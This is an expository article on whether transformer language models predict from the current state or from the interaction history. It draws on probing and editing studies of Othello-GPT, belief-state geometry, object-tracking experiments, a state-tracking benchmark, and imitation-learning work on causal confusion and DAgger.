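# Whether Language Models Reason from the Current State or from Their Interaction History

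## States, histories and when two histories are equivalent

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Many of the texts people now give these models record a step-by-step process, such as the moves of a chess game, a solver's attempts at a logic puzzle, or the commands an automated assistant has typed and the replies it got. At each point in the process, the current situation is often enough to determine which next steps make sense. A player who takes over an adjourned chess game needs the board and hardly ever needs the order in which the pieces got there. But a language model usually receives the record of steps rather than a description of the current situation. Researchers therefore ask whether its predictions depend on the current situation or on the particular path that led to it. The answer matters for reliability because a model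 in use is often given records of paths unlike those in its training data.

### What a transformer takes as input

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A transformer takes as input the whole sequence of tokens so far, called the context. Each pass through the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, contrast this with AlphaGo, a Go program whose network takes a board position as input. A transformer that plays from a list of moves receives those moves, including its own, instead of the board position.

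Attention connects positions in the context. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. For position i, each position j ≤ i gets a weight proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d), where q_i is the query at i, k_j is the key at j, and d is the dimension of these vectors. The layer then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. A position can therefore draw on a token thousands of places back as directly as on the previous one, but never on a later one, which is why this is called causal attention.

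A transformer has no dedicated place for the current state. Older recurrent networks pass a fixed-size vector from each step to the next and overwrite it each time. A transformer instead has access to the intermediate vectors of all earlier tokens, and that store grows with the text. It may well compute a board position at some token and leave it in that token's vectors. But later tokens can use one layer's output only in a higher layer, so updating the state from the previous one at every step would take a new layer each time, and the model would soon run out of layers. Over a long history, the model must therefore either compute the state afresh from many earlier tokens at once or take it from text in which someone, possibly the model itself, has written it down.

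### State, history and the Markov property

The history is the record of earlier steps, observations and replies. The state is what remains of it after one discards everything that makes no difference: the facts about the problem at one moment that suffice to determine which next steps are correct. In symbols, a function f assigns a state f(h) to each history h. It has the Markov property if, whenever f(h) = f(h′),

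Pr(next observation | h, a) = Pr(next observation | h′, a)

for every action a and every possible observation. Given the state, the past adds nothing to prediction. Two different histories that end in the same state are state-equivalent.

The complete history trivially meets this definition, with f(h) = h. It is still a poor state because a record that only grows never repeats, so nothing learned in one situation would carry over to another. A transformer's context can almost certainly hold enough information, but it is less clear whether the network treats histories as equivalent when they are equivalent for the task.

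*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examines backtracking search, in which a solver extends a partial solution and retracts a choice when it cannot lead to a solution. The state consists of the partial assignment, the values still open to each variable, and the alternatives the solver has already tried. Two searches that arrive at the same state have the same viable continuations. The list of tried alternatives is information about the past, but it belongs to the state because the search needs it to continue.

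### Grouping histories by their futures

The idea of defining a state by what can follow it goes back at least to a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957. They called two strings equivalent if no ending added to both makes one valid and the other invalid. A machine with finitely many states can recognise the valid strings exactly when the number of equivalence classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. For example, if the valid strings are binary numbers divisible by three, then 1 and 100 (one and four) are equivalent. Both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by three, so adding the same digits to the end of each gives two numbers that are either both divisible by three or both not. There are three classes, one for each remainder, however long the strings are.

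The theorem concerns all continuations, and looking only at the next symbol can mislead. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified Connect-4, in which two players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. Any two boards with no full column allow the same seven moves, however different the boards are. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board, yet when each column can hold 1,000 disks, it predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states.

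In 2001 Littman, Sutton and Singh extended this idea to uncertain environments with predictive state representations. There the state is a list of predictions for chosen future experiments, each giving the probability of certain observations if the agent takes certain actions. Hu and colleagues apply this to transformers by putting two histories in one class when the model's probabilities for the entire remaining text differ by less than a small tolerance. These classes depend on the model's predictions and need not match the task's own classes. In a very small transformer that they trained on a sliding puzzle with 120 legal positions, almost all histories fell into one class before training because the network chose nearly at random everywhere. Training first split the histories into more classes and later merged many of those classes again. We can therefore learn little from the amount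 of merging without checking which histories the network merged.

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a related literature on which differences between states an agent can afford to ignore. Li, Walsh and Littman gave it a common framework in 2006. The same three researchers summarise the results in a short companion paper (Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*). They list five criteria for treating two states as one, each more permissive than the one before:

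- the states have the same immediate rewards and transitions;
- every action has the same long-run value in both, under any way of behaving;
- every action has the same long-run value in both, under optimal behaviour;
- the best action and its value are the same;
- the best action is the same, whatever its value.

Planning over the merged states still yields optimal behaviour under all of these definitions except the loosest. If two states share only a best action, one may be worth far more than the other, and a planner that merges them will misjudge the actions that lead to them. Similarly, in tests of language models, two situations can call for the same next step without being the same state. How much has to match depends on what the tester wants the model to predict.

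### What to put in the canonical state: a chess example

To compare histories, a tester needs a canonical state, which is written in a fixed form so that equal states have identical text. Choosing what to include in the text is harder than fixing its form. To fix the form, Phua and colleagues list a puzzle's variables in order of their identifiers, so the text does not depend on the order in which the solver set them.

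In chess, different move orders can lead to the same position. In 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4, White brings out a knight and then advances the queen's pawn. In 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3, White makes the same two moves in the other order. Both lines put the same pieces on the same squares with Black to move, but they differ in some of the recorded details, such as the number of moves since the last pawn move or capture.

| Fact | After 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4 | After 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 |
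|---|---|---|
| Pieces, side to move, castling rights | same | same |
| Half-moves since the last capture or pawn move | 0 | 1 |
| Earlier appearances of the position after 1.d4 d5 | 0 | 1 |

The half-move count matters because the fifty-move rule lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Forsyth-Edwards Notation, the usual one-line text for a chess position, includes this count, so the two lines of play have different texts. The notation doesn't record earlier positions, although the laws of chess depend on those too. Under *Article 9*, the international federation FIDE's rules on draws, a game ends at once when the same position has appeared five times, or when each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

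The difference can surface fairly soon. Suppose that from here both players move only their king's knights, repeating the same four half-moves: Black's comes out, White's goes home, Black's goes home, White's comes out. The 1.d4 game ends in a draw after 15 more half-moves, because the position after 1.d4 d5 then occurs for the fifth time. The 1.Nf3 game lasts one half-move longer. By the strict standard of Myhill and Nerode, the two openings therefore lead to different states, since the sixteenth half-move is legal after 1.Nf3 but not after 1.d4.

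The difference between the two openings rarely matters when choosing Black's reply. To test whether a model proposes legal moves, the state only needs to include the positions of the pieces, the side to move, castling rights and any possible en passant capture. Under that definition, the two openings are state-equivalent histories and can be fairly compared. If the model has to say when a player may claim a draw, the comparison is unfair because the answer can depend on earlier moves, and a model that answered differently after each opening could be right. A prediction is history-dependent if it changes when the history changes but the state does not, so a finding of history dependence is valid only if the tester's definition of the state includes everything the task requires.

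### When part of the state is hidden

In many tasks nobody can write down the full state, because part of it is out of sight. A card player does not know the other hands, and a programmer may not know which of two services has crashed. What takes the place of the state here is the belief state: the probabilities of the possible hidden states, given everything observed so far. If b(x) is the current probability of hidden state x, and the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule makes the new probability of state i proportional to

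Σ_x b(x) · Pr(i, o | x, a).

Suppose a key is equally likely to be in the left or the right room, and a detector reports the correct room 80% of the time, with independent errors. One reading of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.8, and two raise it to about 0.94. The probability is 0.5 after "left" then "right", after "right" then "left", and after no readings. These three histories are state-equivalent, although the first two end in different observations.

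A model that answered differently after two readings of "left" than after one would be responding to a real change in the belief state. It would show history dependence only if it answered differently after "left, right" than after "right, left". The example also shows that the latest observation cannot replace the history when part of the state is hidden. Calculating exact belief states requires complete knowledge of how the environment produces its observations. Testers rarely have this knowledge outside small artificial problems, so they can establish only roughly which histories are equivalent.

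### Readable, used and sufficient

Discussions of whether a model "has" the state tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Researchers can test whether the state is readable from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. They train a probe, a small classifier, to recover a fact such as the contents of a board square from those activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information.

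Whether the model uses that information is a separate question. Rosario Freytes (2026) points out in *Architecture Before the Formula* that one stage of a computation can preserve a distinction perfectly while leaving it unavailable to the next. The paper constructs two encodings that preserve the same information, but in one of them, no later component confined to a single token position can recover all of it. A probe is also a later component, and it may not extract the same information as the rest of the network. To get evidence that the model uses the information, researchers alter the activations to encode a different state and check whether the predictions change to match.

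Even if a model computes the state, the state may not be sufficient to determine its predictions. A network could compute the chess board, use it for most of its output, and still assign different probabilities depending on the order of the opening moves. Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in transformers they trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan. The activations appeared to encode the taxi's location, and nearly every predicted turn was valid. But the street map implied by the models' outputs looked little like Manhattan, and route planning failed when the researchers added detours.

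Most tests with paired histories measure sufficiency. Testers check whether a model accepts the same continuations after two state-equivalent histories (the compression test), replace one such history with another in the prompt (history transplant), or give the model only the problem and the current canonical state (state-rebuilt inference). A good result on such a test doesn't by itself show that the model uses the state, since the Connect-4 "model" with its fixed seven probabilities can get one while ignoring both the history and the board.

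### Three views

One view holds that learning to predict the next token leads a model to compute the current state and base its predictions on it. A rival view holds that the model learns to predict from features of the history, which agree with the state on familiar histories but can differ from it on unfamiliar ones. A third view holds that the history is evidence about things the problem doesn't specify, so a model that uses it is often predicting well, and depending on the history is not in itself a fault.

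## The view that models compute the current state

Training adjusts a language model to give high probability to the token that comes next. If the state determines what can come next, a network that computes the state should predict better than one that doesn't. Memorising every history would be impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, while one procedure for computing the state covers them all. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) quote a popular version of this view from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, who said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality behind it. They then give a more precise argument.

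### Why forgetting would cost accuracy

A next-token predictor can need a fact that makes no difference to the next token, because the fact may matter a few tokens later. Suppose a text consists of groups of three bits. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a model that dropped it could only guess the third. To predict well at every position, a model must distinguish all histories that have different futures, even when those histories give the same probabilities for the next token.

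*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses "belief state" broadly to mean any summary of the history that predicts the whole future as well as the history does. In a game where both players see everything and choose their moves based only on the board, the board is such a summary. Shai and colleagues therefore expect transformers trained on game records to represent the board.

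The argument has two gaps. First, the theorem behind it concerns recurrent networks, which can access the past only through the vector they carry forward. A transformer processing the third bit can still access the first in its context, so it has less need to keep a summary ready. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious, and they treat it as a hypothesis to test. Second, the argument shows that a good predictor must distinguish histories with different futures, but not that it must treat histories with the same future alike. At the lowest possible loss, the output probabilities after two histories with the same future would have to agree, at least for histories that occur in training. Real models fall short of that optimum, so their probabilities may differ.

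### Reading and editing an Othello board

The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own. A list of moves doesn't include the flips, so the colour of the disc on a square can depend on many earlier moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares in the order of play, without the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, the error rate was still only 0.02%. Some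 boards in those games can also arise from other openings, so this control rules out memorised move sequences but not familiar boards.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. Small neural network probes misclassified 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained transformer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board from whatever record of the moves the activations contain. The poor result on the untrained transformer only partly addresses this worry, since training might just make the moves easier to extract.

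In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry by changing the labels. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% using the colours. The relative labels are presumably more useful to the network because the same rule for legal moves then applies on every turn.

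Both groups also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations at the last move, from the fourth layer up, until the probe's output was a board with one square changed. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, and counted moves that it wrongly included or missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can produce. No history in the training data leads to these boards, so the model can't have memorised what follows them. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by just adding a vector to the activations at each layer, with 0.10 errors after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one. These edits are the strongest evidence for the view, because the predictions followed the board in the activations when it contradicted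 the moves in the context.

Othello-GPT, however, recomputes the board at every position in the game rather than replaying the game move by move. Attention heads in the first layer spread information about which squares the players have used, and a probe placed directly after them can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's. The following layers compute who owns each disc.

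*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step procedure in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. This description does not fully fit the second half of the game. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues increasingly found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. By then most squares are full and a large share of the empty ones are legal, so simpler cues may be enough to find legal moves. Edits to the board still worked in end games, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network apparently uses both the board and some shortcuts.

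### Belief states as points in a triangle

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board. To test the view when part of the state is hidden, Shai and colleagues used small artificial processes that move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. One process has three hidden states, so a belief about its current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. One can draw this belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

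The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on the symbols alone and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs across inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting alone did not create the fractal.

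The three-bit process above tested whether the network keeps information it doesn't need yet. Many of the process's 36 belief states have identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). The full pattern appeared only in the activations of all layers together.

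These results show that the belief can be read from the network, but Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses it to predict. In the triangle experiment, the belief occupied two of the 64 dimensions, and the other 62 may separate histories that lead to the same belief.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how the network arrives at the belief. Bayes' rule works recursively, with each belief computed from the last, but attention has to handle all earlier symbols at once. In their one-layer transformers, attention computes approximately

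Pr(S) + Σ_k [Pr(S | z_k) − Pr(S)],

where S is the current hidden state and z_k is the symbol at position k. Each symbol thus makes its own correction to the starting estimate, as if the network had seen no other. The corrections shrink with distance, and in one model each step back multiplied the attention weight by 0.55. The sum leaves out interactions between symbols, so it differs from the true belief, and the feedforward part of the layer then brings it close to the correct value. Here too the network computes the belief from the whole history at each position.

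Realistic tasks have far too many possible states for a network to give each one its own dimension. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Transformers learn factored representations*, where they trained networks on a single stream of tokens that combined five independent processes. Representing a joint belief about all five processes takes 242 dimensions, while representing a separate belief about each takes 10 in total, and the networks' activations came to use about 10. When the processes depended on each other, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first, although this made their predictions less accurate, and added dimensions only later. A network at that early stage would treat some histories as the same when it should distinguish them, because it would ignore the correlations between processes.

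The evidence from more natural text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while an added signal pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction, which was the hidden state, usually stayed the same from one token to the next and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. A linear probe on a small transformer trained on this text identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up. But a second transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached 52% on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising how each direction affects the text, and knowing how the hidden state moves added only a little.

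### Two ways to follow a sequence of swaps

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the procedure that language models use to produce a state. They trained models to track three or five objects through a sequence of rearrangements and report the order after each one. Many other state-tracking problems reduce to the version with five objects.

Suppose three objects start in the order ABC and are swapped four times: positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. A person tracking the order after each swap would write BAC, BCA, ACB and CAB. A transformer that tracked the order this way in its activations, one swap at a time, would need a new layer for every swap.

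The associative method avoids this by combining neighbouring steps without first computing the order they will act on. The first two swaps together move the first object to the end and shift the other two forward, and the last two happen to have the same effect. Applying that effect twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB, so the method reaches the right answer in two rounds instead of four. The table shows what the swaps combined at each position would do to ABC.

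| Position | Swap | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | BAC (swap 1) | BAC (swap 1) |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | BCA (swaps 1–2) | BCA (swaps 1–2) |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | BCA (swaps 2–3) | ACB (swaps 1–3) |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | BCA (swaps 3–4) | CAB (swaps 1–4) |

Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Most of the intermediate results describe how a stretch of the history rearranges any starting order, not a state that the objects were ever in.

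Other models learned a parity shortcut first. Each order of three objects can be reached only by an even number of swaps or only by an odd number. After four swaps starting from ABC, for example, the order must be ABC, BCA or CAB. Finding the parity only requires counting, which a transformer can do in a few early layers however long the sequence is. These models then used a version of the associative method to choose among the remaining orders.

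To tell the methods apart, Li and colleagues ran a model on a sequence with a changed first step. They copied in the activations from the original sequence up to some position in one layer, and checked whether this restored the original answer. With the associative method, information about the first step travels towards the end in jumps that double in length, so they had to copy a longer stretch in deeper layers. In the parity models, copying a shorter stretch in the middle layers restored part of the answer but not its parity. They found no evidence that any model followed the steps one by one.

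Models that used the purely associative method usually generalised better to longer sequences, and they learned faster. The parity models still got the parity right at lengths where they had started to get the full order wrong. Which method a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and starting weights, but sometimes only on the order of the training examples. Two models with near-perfect scores on familiar lengths can therefore fail at different points on longer histories.

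This is good evidence that transformers can learn to compute a state efficiently, but weaker evidence that ordinary training makes them do so, because these models were trained to predict the correct state at every step.

### Gathering operations at the final token

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models trained on ordinary text and code: Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt described the contents of seven boxes, listed operations that put objects in, removed them or moved them between boxes, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". The models had to complete the sentence without writing out any reasoning.

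The researchers first asked whether a model keeps the contents of all the boxes up to date as the text goes on, or gathers what it needs only once the query names a box. They trained some probes on the final token's activations to predict where each object was, and others to predict only whether it was in the queried box. For objects that the prompt mentioned, the location probes were less than 30% accurate on CodeLlama, where chance is about 12%. The probes for whether an object was in the queried box were nearly 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. The gap is large even allowing for the second task being easier.

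A model might still keep a separate record for each box at the point where an operation changes it. In CodeLlama, probes at those points found only 29% of the objects then in the box, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were there. At the final token, the figures were 63% and 57%.

The remaining possibility was that the model works through the operations in order at the final token, one layer after another. If so, probes would find the queried box's earlier contents in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. But both kinds of probe did best in roughly the same layers. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern in both the box and the layer tests. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant operations in parallel once they reach the query, and keep no running state.

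Their study of removals shows how this can go wrong. When a prompt contains "Remove the jar from Box 2", the models mark the word "jar" in their activations, which makes the jar a less likely answer for every box. This flaw causes no errors in the original benchmark because each object occurs only once. The researchers wrote three new kinds of prompt in which the flaw should cause errors, and measured how often the models wrongly left the object out.

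| Prompt | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove one of two pills that are in different boxes | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from a single layer brought the object back in 66%, 73% and 24% of CodeLlama's failures of the first, second and third kinds. The first and third kinds clearly depend on history, because the same boxes with the same contents could have come about with no removal in the text. The larger model nearly always answered correctly when an object returned, so gathering operations in parallel does not inevitably cause the third kind of failure.

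Even without empty boxes, CodeLlama listed the exact contents after one operation only 12.6% of the time, although most of the analysis used prompts where its first answer was right. The task may also explain the contrast with the permutation models. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in each operation lets a model look up its answer, whereas a list of swaps never names the object that ends up first.

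### The depth limit

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that the transformer architecture makes it harder to maintain a running state. Each update to the state requires a new layer, so a long history uses up the layers. A problem can also appear after a single step, because the lower layers at later tokens can't access what the upper layers computed at an earlier one.

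Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man who takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank and then, when asked about the same bank, replied that it was highly likely to have a cash machine. They draw on earlier experiments with Gemma 2, in which the network interpreted "bank" as a river bank only in its deeper layers. At later words, the lower layers relied on the usual link between banks and cash machines. The researchers acknowledge that newer models make this mistake much less often.

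The limit affects some tasks more than others. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a network with a number of layers proportional to log n can recognise regular languages (those a finite-state machine can recognise) in strings of length n. The associative method shows how this is possible. The proof establishes that suitable networks exist, but not that training will produce them.

Some sequences of updates can also be replaced by a single calculation, s_t = g(s_0, x_1, …, x_t), which gives the state after t steps directly from the starting state s_0 and the inputs x_1 to x_t. The key detector in the previous section is an example. Each "left" reading multiplies the odds of the left room by four and each "right" reading divides them by four, so the odds are 4^(L − R), where L and R are the numbers of "left" and "right" readings. A model can therefore compute the exact belief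 state by counting the readings, without updating the state after each one. A model can also write the state out as text, which makes the state available at the bottom layer again, though Mozer and colleagues consider this inefficient.

### StateBench and its four levels

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by the kind of update they contain. Its benchmark, StateBench, tests whether a model can give the final values of variables after reading a list of up to 64,000 assignments.

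| Level | Typical update | What fixes the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| r-trivial | set x to 4, permanently | the only assignment to x |
| aperiodic | set x to 4, later set x to 2 | the last assignment to x |
| soluble | add 5 to x | the last fixed value and every addition since |
| general finite | swap x and y | every swap that moved the value now in x |

At the first two levels, a model can find the answer by looking up one line, though at the second it must find the last relevant one. At the third, it must add up many lines. At the fourth, it must follow the swaps even to know which lines are relevant.

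Which of these levels a transformer can handle at every input length depends on its assumed numerical precision. With standard attention, it can handle the first level at fixed precision and also part of the second at somewhat higher precision. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with an idealised form of attention, whose precision grows with input length, can handle exactly the first three. Under the same conjecture, no fixed-depth transformer in these models can handle the fourth level at every length.

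Training experiments largely matched the theory. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained on lists of 8 to 256 assignments, learned the first two levels at those lengths but lost accuracy on longer lists. They did not fully learn the fourth level even at the training lengths. Recurrent networks of the same size generalised perfectly on the first three levels but only partly on the fourth.

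Four frontier models released in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did well on the benchmark's first two levels. On the third and fourth, their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input. A lack of layers probably doesn't fully explain the drop, since combining steps in pairs would take only 16 rounds for 64,000 assignments. More likely, training didn't produce a procedure that works reliably at that length. These harder updates also matter outside the benchmark. In a set of ordinary Python functions, many had outputs that depended on the values at a large share of the steps.

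The smaller pretrained models were also sensitive to wording. Some scored close to the maximum on the easiest level in one text format and close to chance when the same updates appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. A general procedure for computing the state would not depend so heavily on how the updates look.

### A state computed on demand

A narrower version of the view still holds, in which a model can compute the current state on demand without having kept it since the previous step. Othello-GPT's predictions follow the board represented in its activations, and CodeLlama's activations at the final token contain much of the information about what is in the queried box. A state computed on demand still fits the definition of a state, and it can be accurate when the history is short and the updates are simple.

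But a transformer that computes the state from the transcript uses the whole record for every prediction, so a removal that left the state unchanged can still change the answer. Storing the state would avoid this problem. Such errors can occur even when a probe reads the state accurately, and some models that pass probes fail when researchers directly compare how they handle equal states. The reliability of the computed state therefore depends on whether the history resembles those from which the model learned to compute it.

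## The view that models learn to predict from the path

In a typical training record, the correct next step correlates with both the state and many features of the path. For example, a driver who is braking now was probably braking a moment ago. The rival view holds that a model trained on full records will rely on such features wherever they predict well, because training does little to separate them from the state.

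### What the training loss leaves open

The training loss averages over only the combinations of state and history that occur in the data. Phua and colleagues point out that any predictor that fits this joint distribution gets a low loss, whether it uses the state, the path or both.

Suppose a solver in every training record reaches a contradiction exactly ten assignments after it last backtracked. A model could learn to backtrack when the state contains a contradiction, or to backtrack after ten assignments. Both rules have the same loss, but only the first works on a new problem where the contradiction comes after six assignments. Real cues from the path are less reliable than this one, so the state rule would usually have a somewhat lower loss. But a network that has already learned a cue with 95% accuracy has little remaining error from which to learn the state rule.

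The data may also contain no examples that would show the cue is unreliable. Phua and colleagues trained on the records of a solver with fixed rules for choosing variables and values. Such a solver should take only one path through a given problem, so the records would never show the same state of the same problem after two different histories. The loss therefore doesn't depend on what the model would predict after the second history. In Othello-GPT's random training games, by contrast, many early boards are reached through several move orders, which may be part of the reason its predictions follow the board so closely.

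The state rule in these puzzles is not especially hard to learn, since a small network given only the facts of the state solves nearly all of them. If a transformer trained on full records does much worse, the likely cause is that it can fit those records without learning the rule.

### Brake lights and copied actions

Researchers in robotics met this problem before language models were common. In imitation learning, a program learns to act from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action from what the expert could observe. Training a language model on the records of a solver or an agent applies the same method to text.

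de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. On the road, it brakes only if the light is already on. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrians instead, and drives better. They call this causal confusion, and its usual symptom is that a program with more information acts worse.

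To produce the effect deliberately, researchers added the expert's previous action to the input in five standard control tasks and video games. The resulting programs needed many more demonstrations to match programs without that input, or never matched them. In the game Pong, the program given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played.

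They also reprinted results by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in a realistic video game and gave only one of them the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

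The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, but all three driving measures favoured the network without history. Someone who looked only at the first row would have chosen the wrong network. Developers risk the same mistake with language models if they test them on held-out records from the source of the training data.

The most common cue of this kind is the previous action. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. A "copycat" that repeats the expert's last action is right at every step except the one where the light changes. If the copycat drives the car, it keeps repeating its own braking and never moves off. The researchers expect copying when an expert's successive actions are strongly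 correlated and the program trained to imitate the expert can easily recover past actions from its input.

They tested this on six simulated robots, giving each program the joint positions from the last two moments. For every robot, the cloned program's next action was easier to predict from its previous nine actions than the expert's was. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. On another robot, some clones never started to move.

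Wen and colleagues then trained a version with a penalty for keeping information about the previous action beyond what the next action reveals. On Hopper, its error in predicting the expert's actions was about ten times higher than the plain clone's, yet it earned an average reward of 683, compared with the clone's 293. The expert earned 1,780, so copying the previous action was only part of the difficulty.

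Despite these results, a program can still benefit from its history. Joint positions at one moment leave out the robot's speed, which is part of its state, but positions at two moments reveal it. Even plain clones earned more with two moments than with one on five of the six robots. The history contained both this missing part of the state and a misleading cue, and training on the expert's recordings did not teach the clones to tell them apart.

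### Compounding error and DAgger

An older explanation for poor imitation is that mistakes compound, even without misleading cues. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that a program's actions affect what it observes next. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it hasn't learned what to do and is likely to make more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make up to about n²ε mistakes over n steps. For ε = 0.01 and n = 50, that is 25 mistakes, compared with 0.5 if the program always returned to the expert's states.

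Text prediction has the same problem. Suppose the correct text is one bit repeated 50 times, and a model predicts each bit by copying the last one, with a 1% chance of writing the wrong bit. With the correct previous bits in its input, it makes 0.5 mistakes on average. When it reads its own output instead, one slip makes every later bit wrong until a second slip reverses it, and the expected number of mistakes is

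n/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(n+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2 ≈ 9.4.

Ross and colleagues cite this formula from Matti Kääriäinen to show that the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the length when ε is small.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a program on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the program and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
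4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train again, and repeat from step 2.
5. Keep the version that does best in validation.

The extra cost is at most roughly u·n·ε, where ε is now the error rate in states that the programs reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. This is a large improvement when the expert can recover quickly. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as n, and the guarantee is no better than before.

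DAgger can also stop a model from copying its last action. When a copycat car sits still at a green light, the expert's answer is to accelerate, so the new data contain cases where repeating the last action is wrong. For the two-legged robot in Wen and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 questions to the expert raised the reward from 592 to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. However, DAgger requires an available expert, and de Haan and colleagues found that it needed tens of thousands of answers on Hopper to match what their own method achieved with far fewer.

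### Unfamiliar states and inconsistent answers

Compounding error and history dependence can occur separately. A chess program that sees only the board can't depend on the order of earlier moves, but one blunder may still lead it into positions unlike any in its training games. A model that reads the list of moves might respond differently to 1.Nf3 d5 2.d4 and 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3, which reach the same position, even though that position is common in its training games and nobody has made a mistake.

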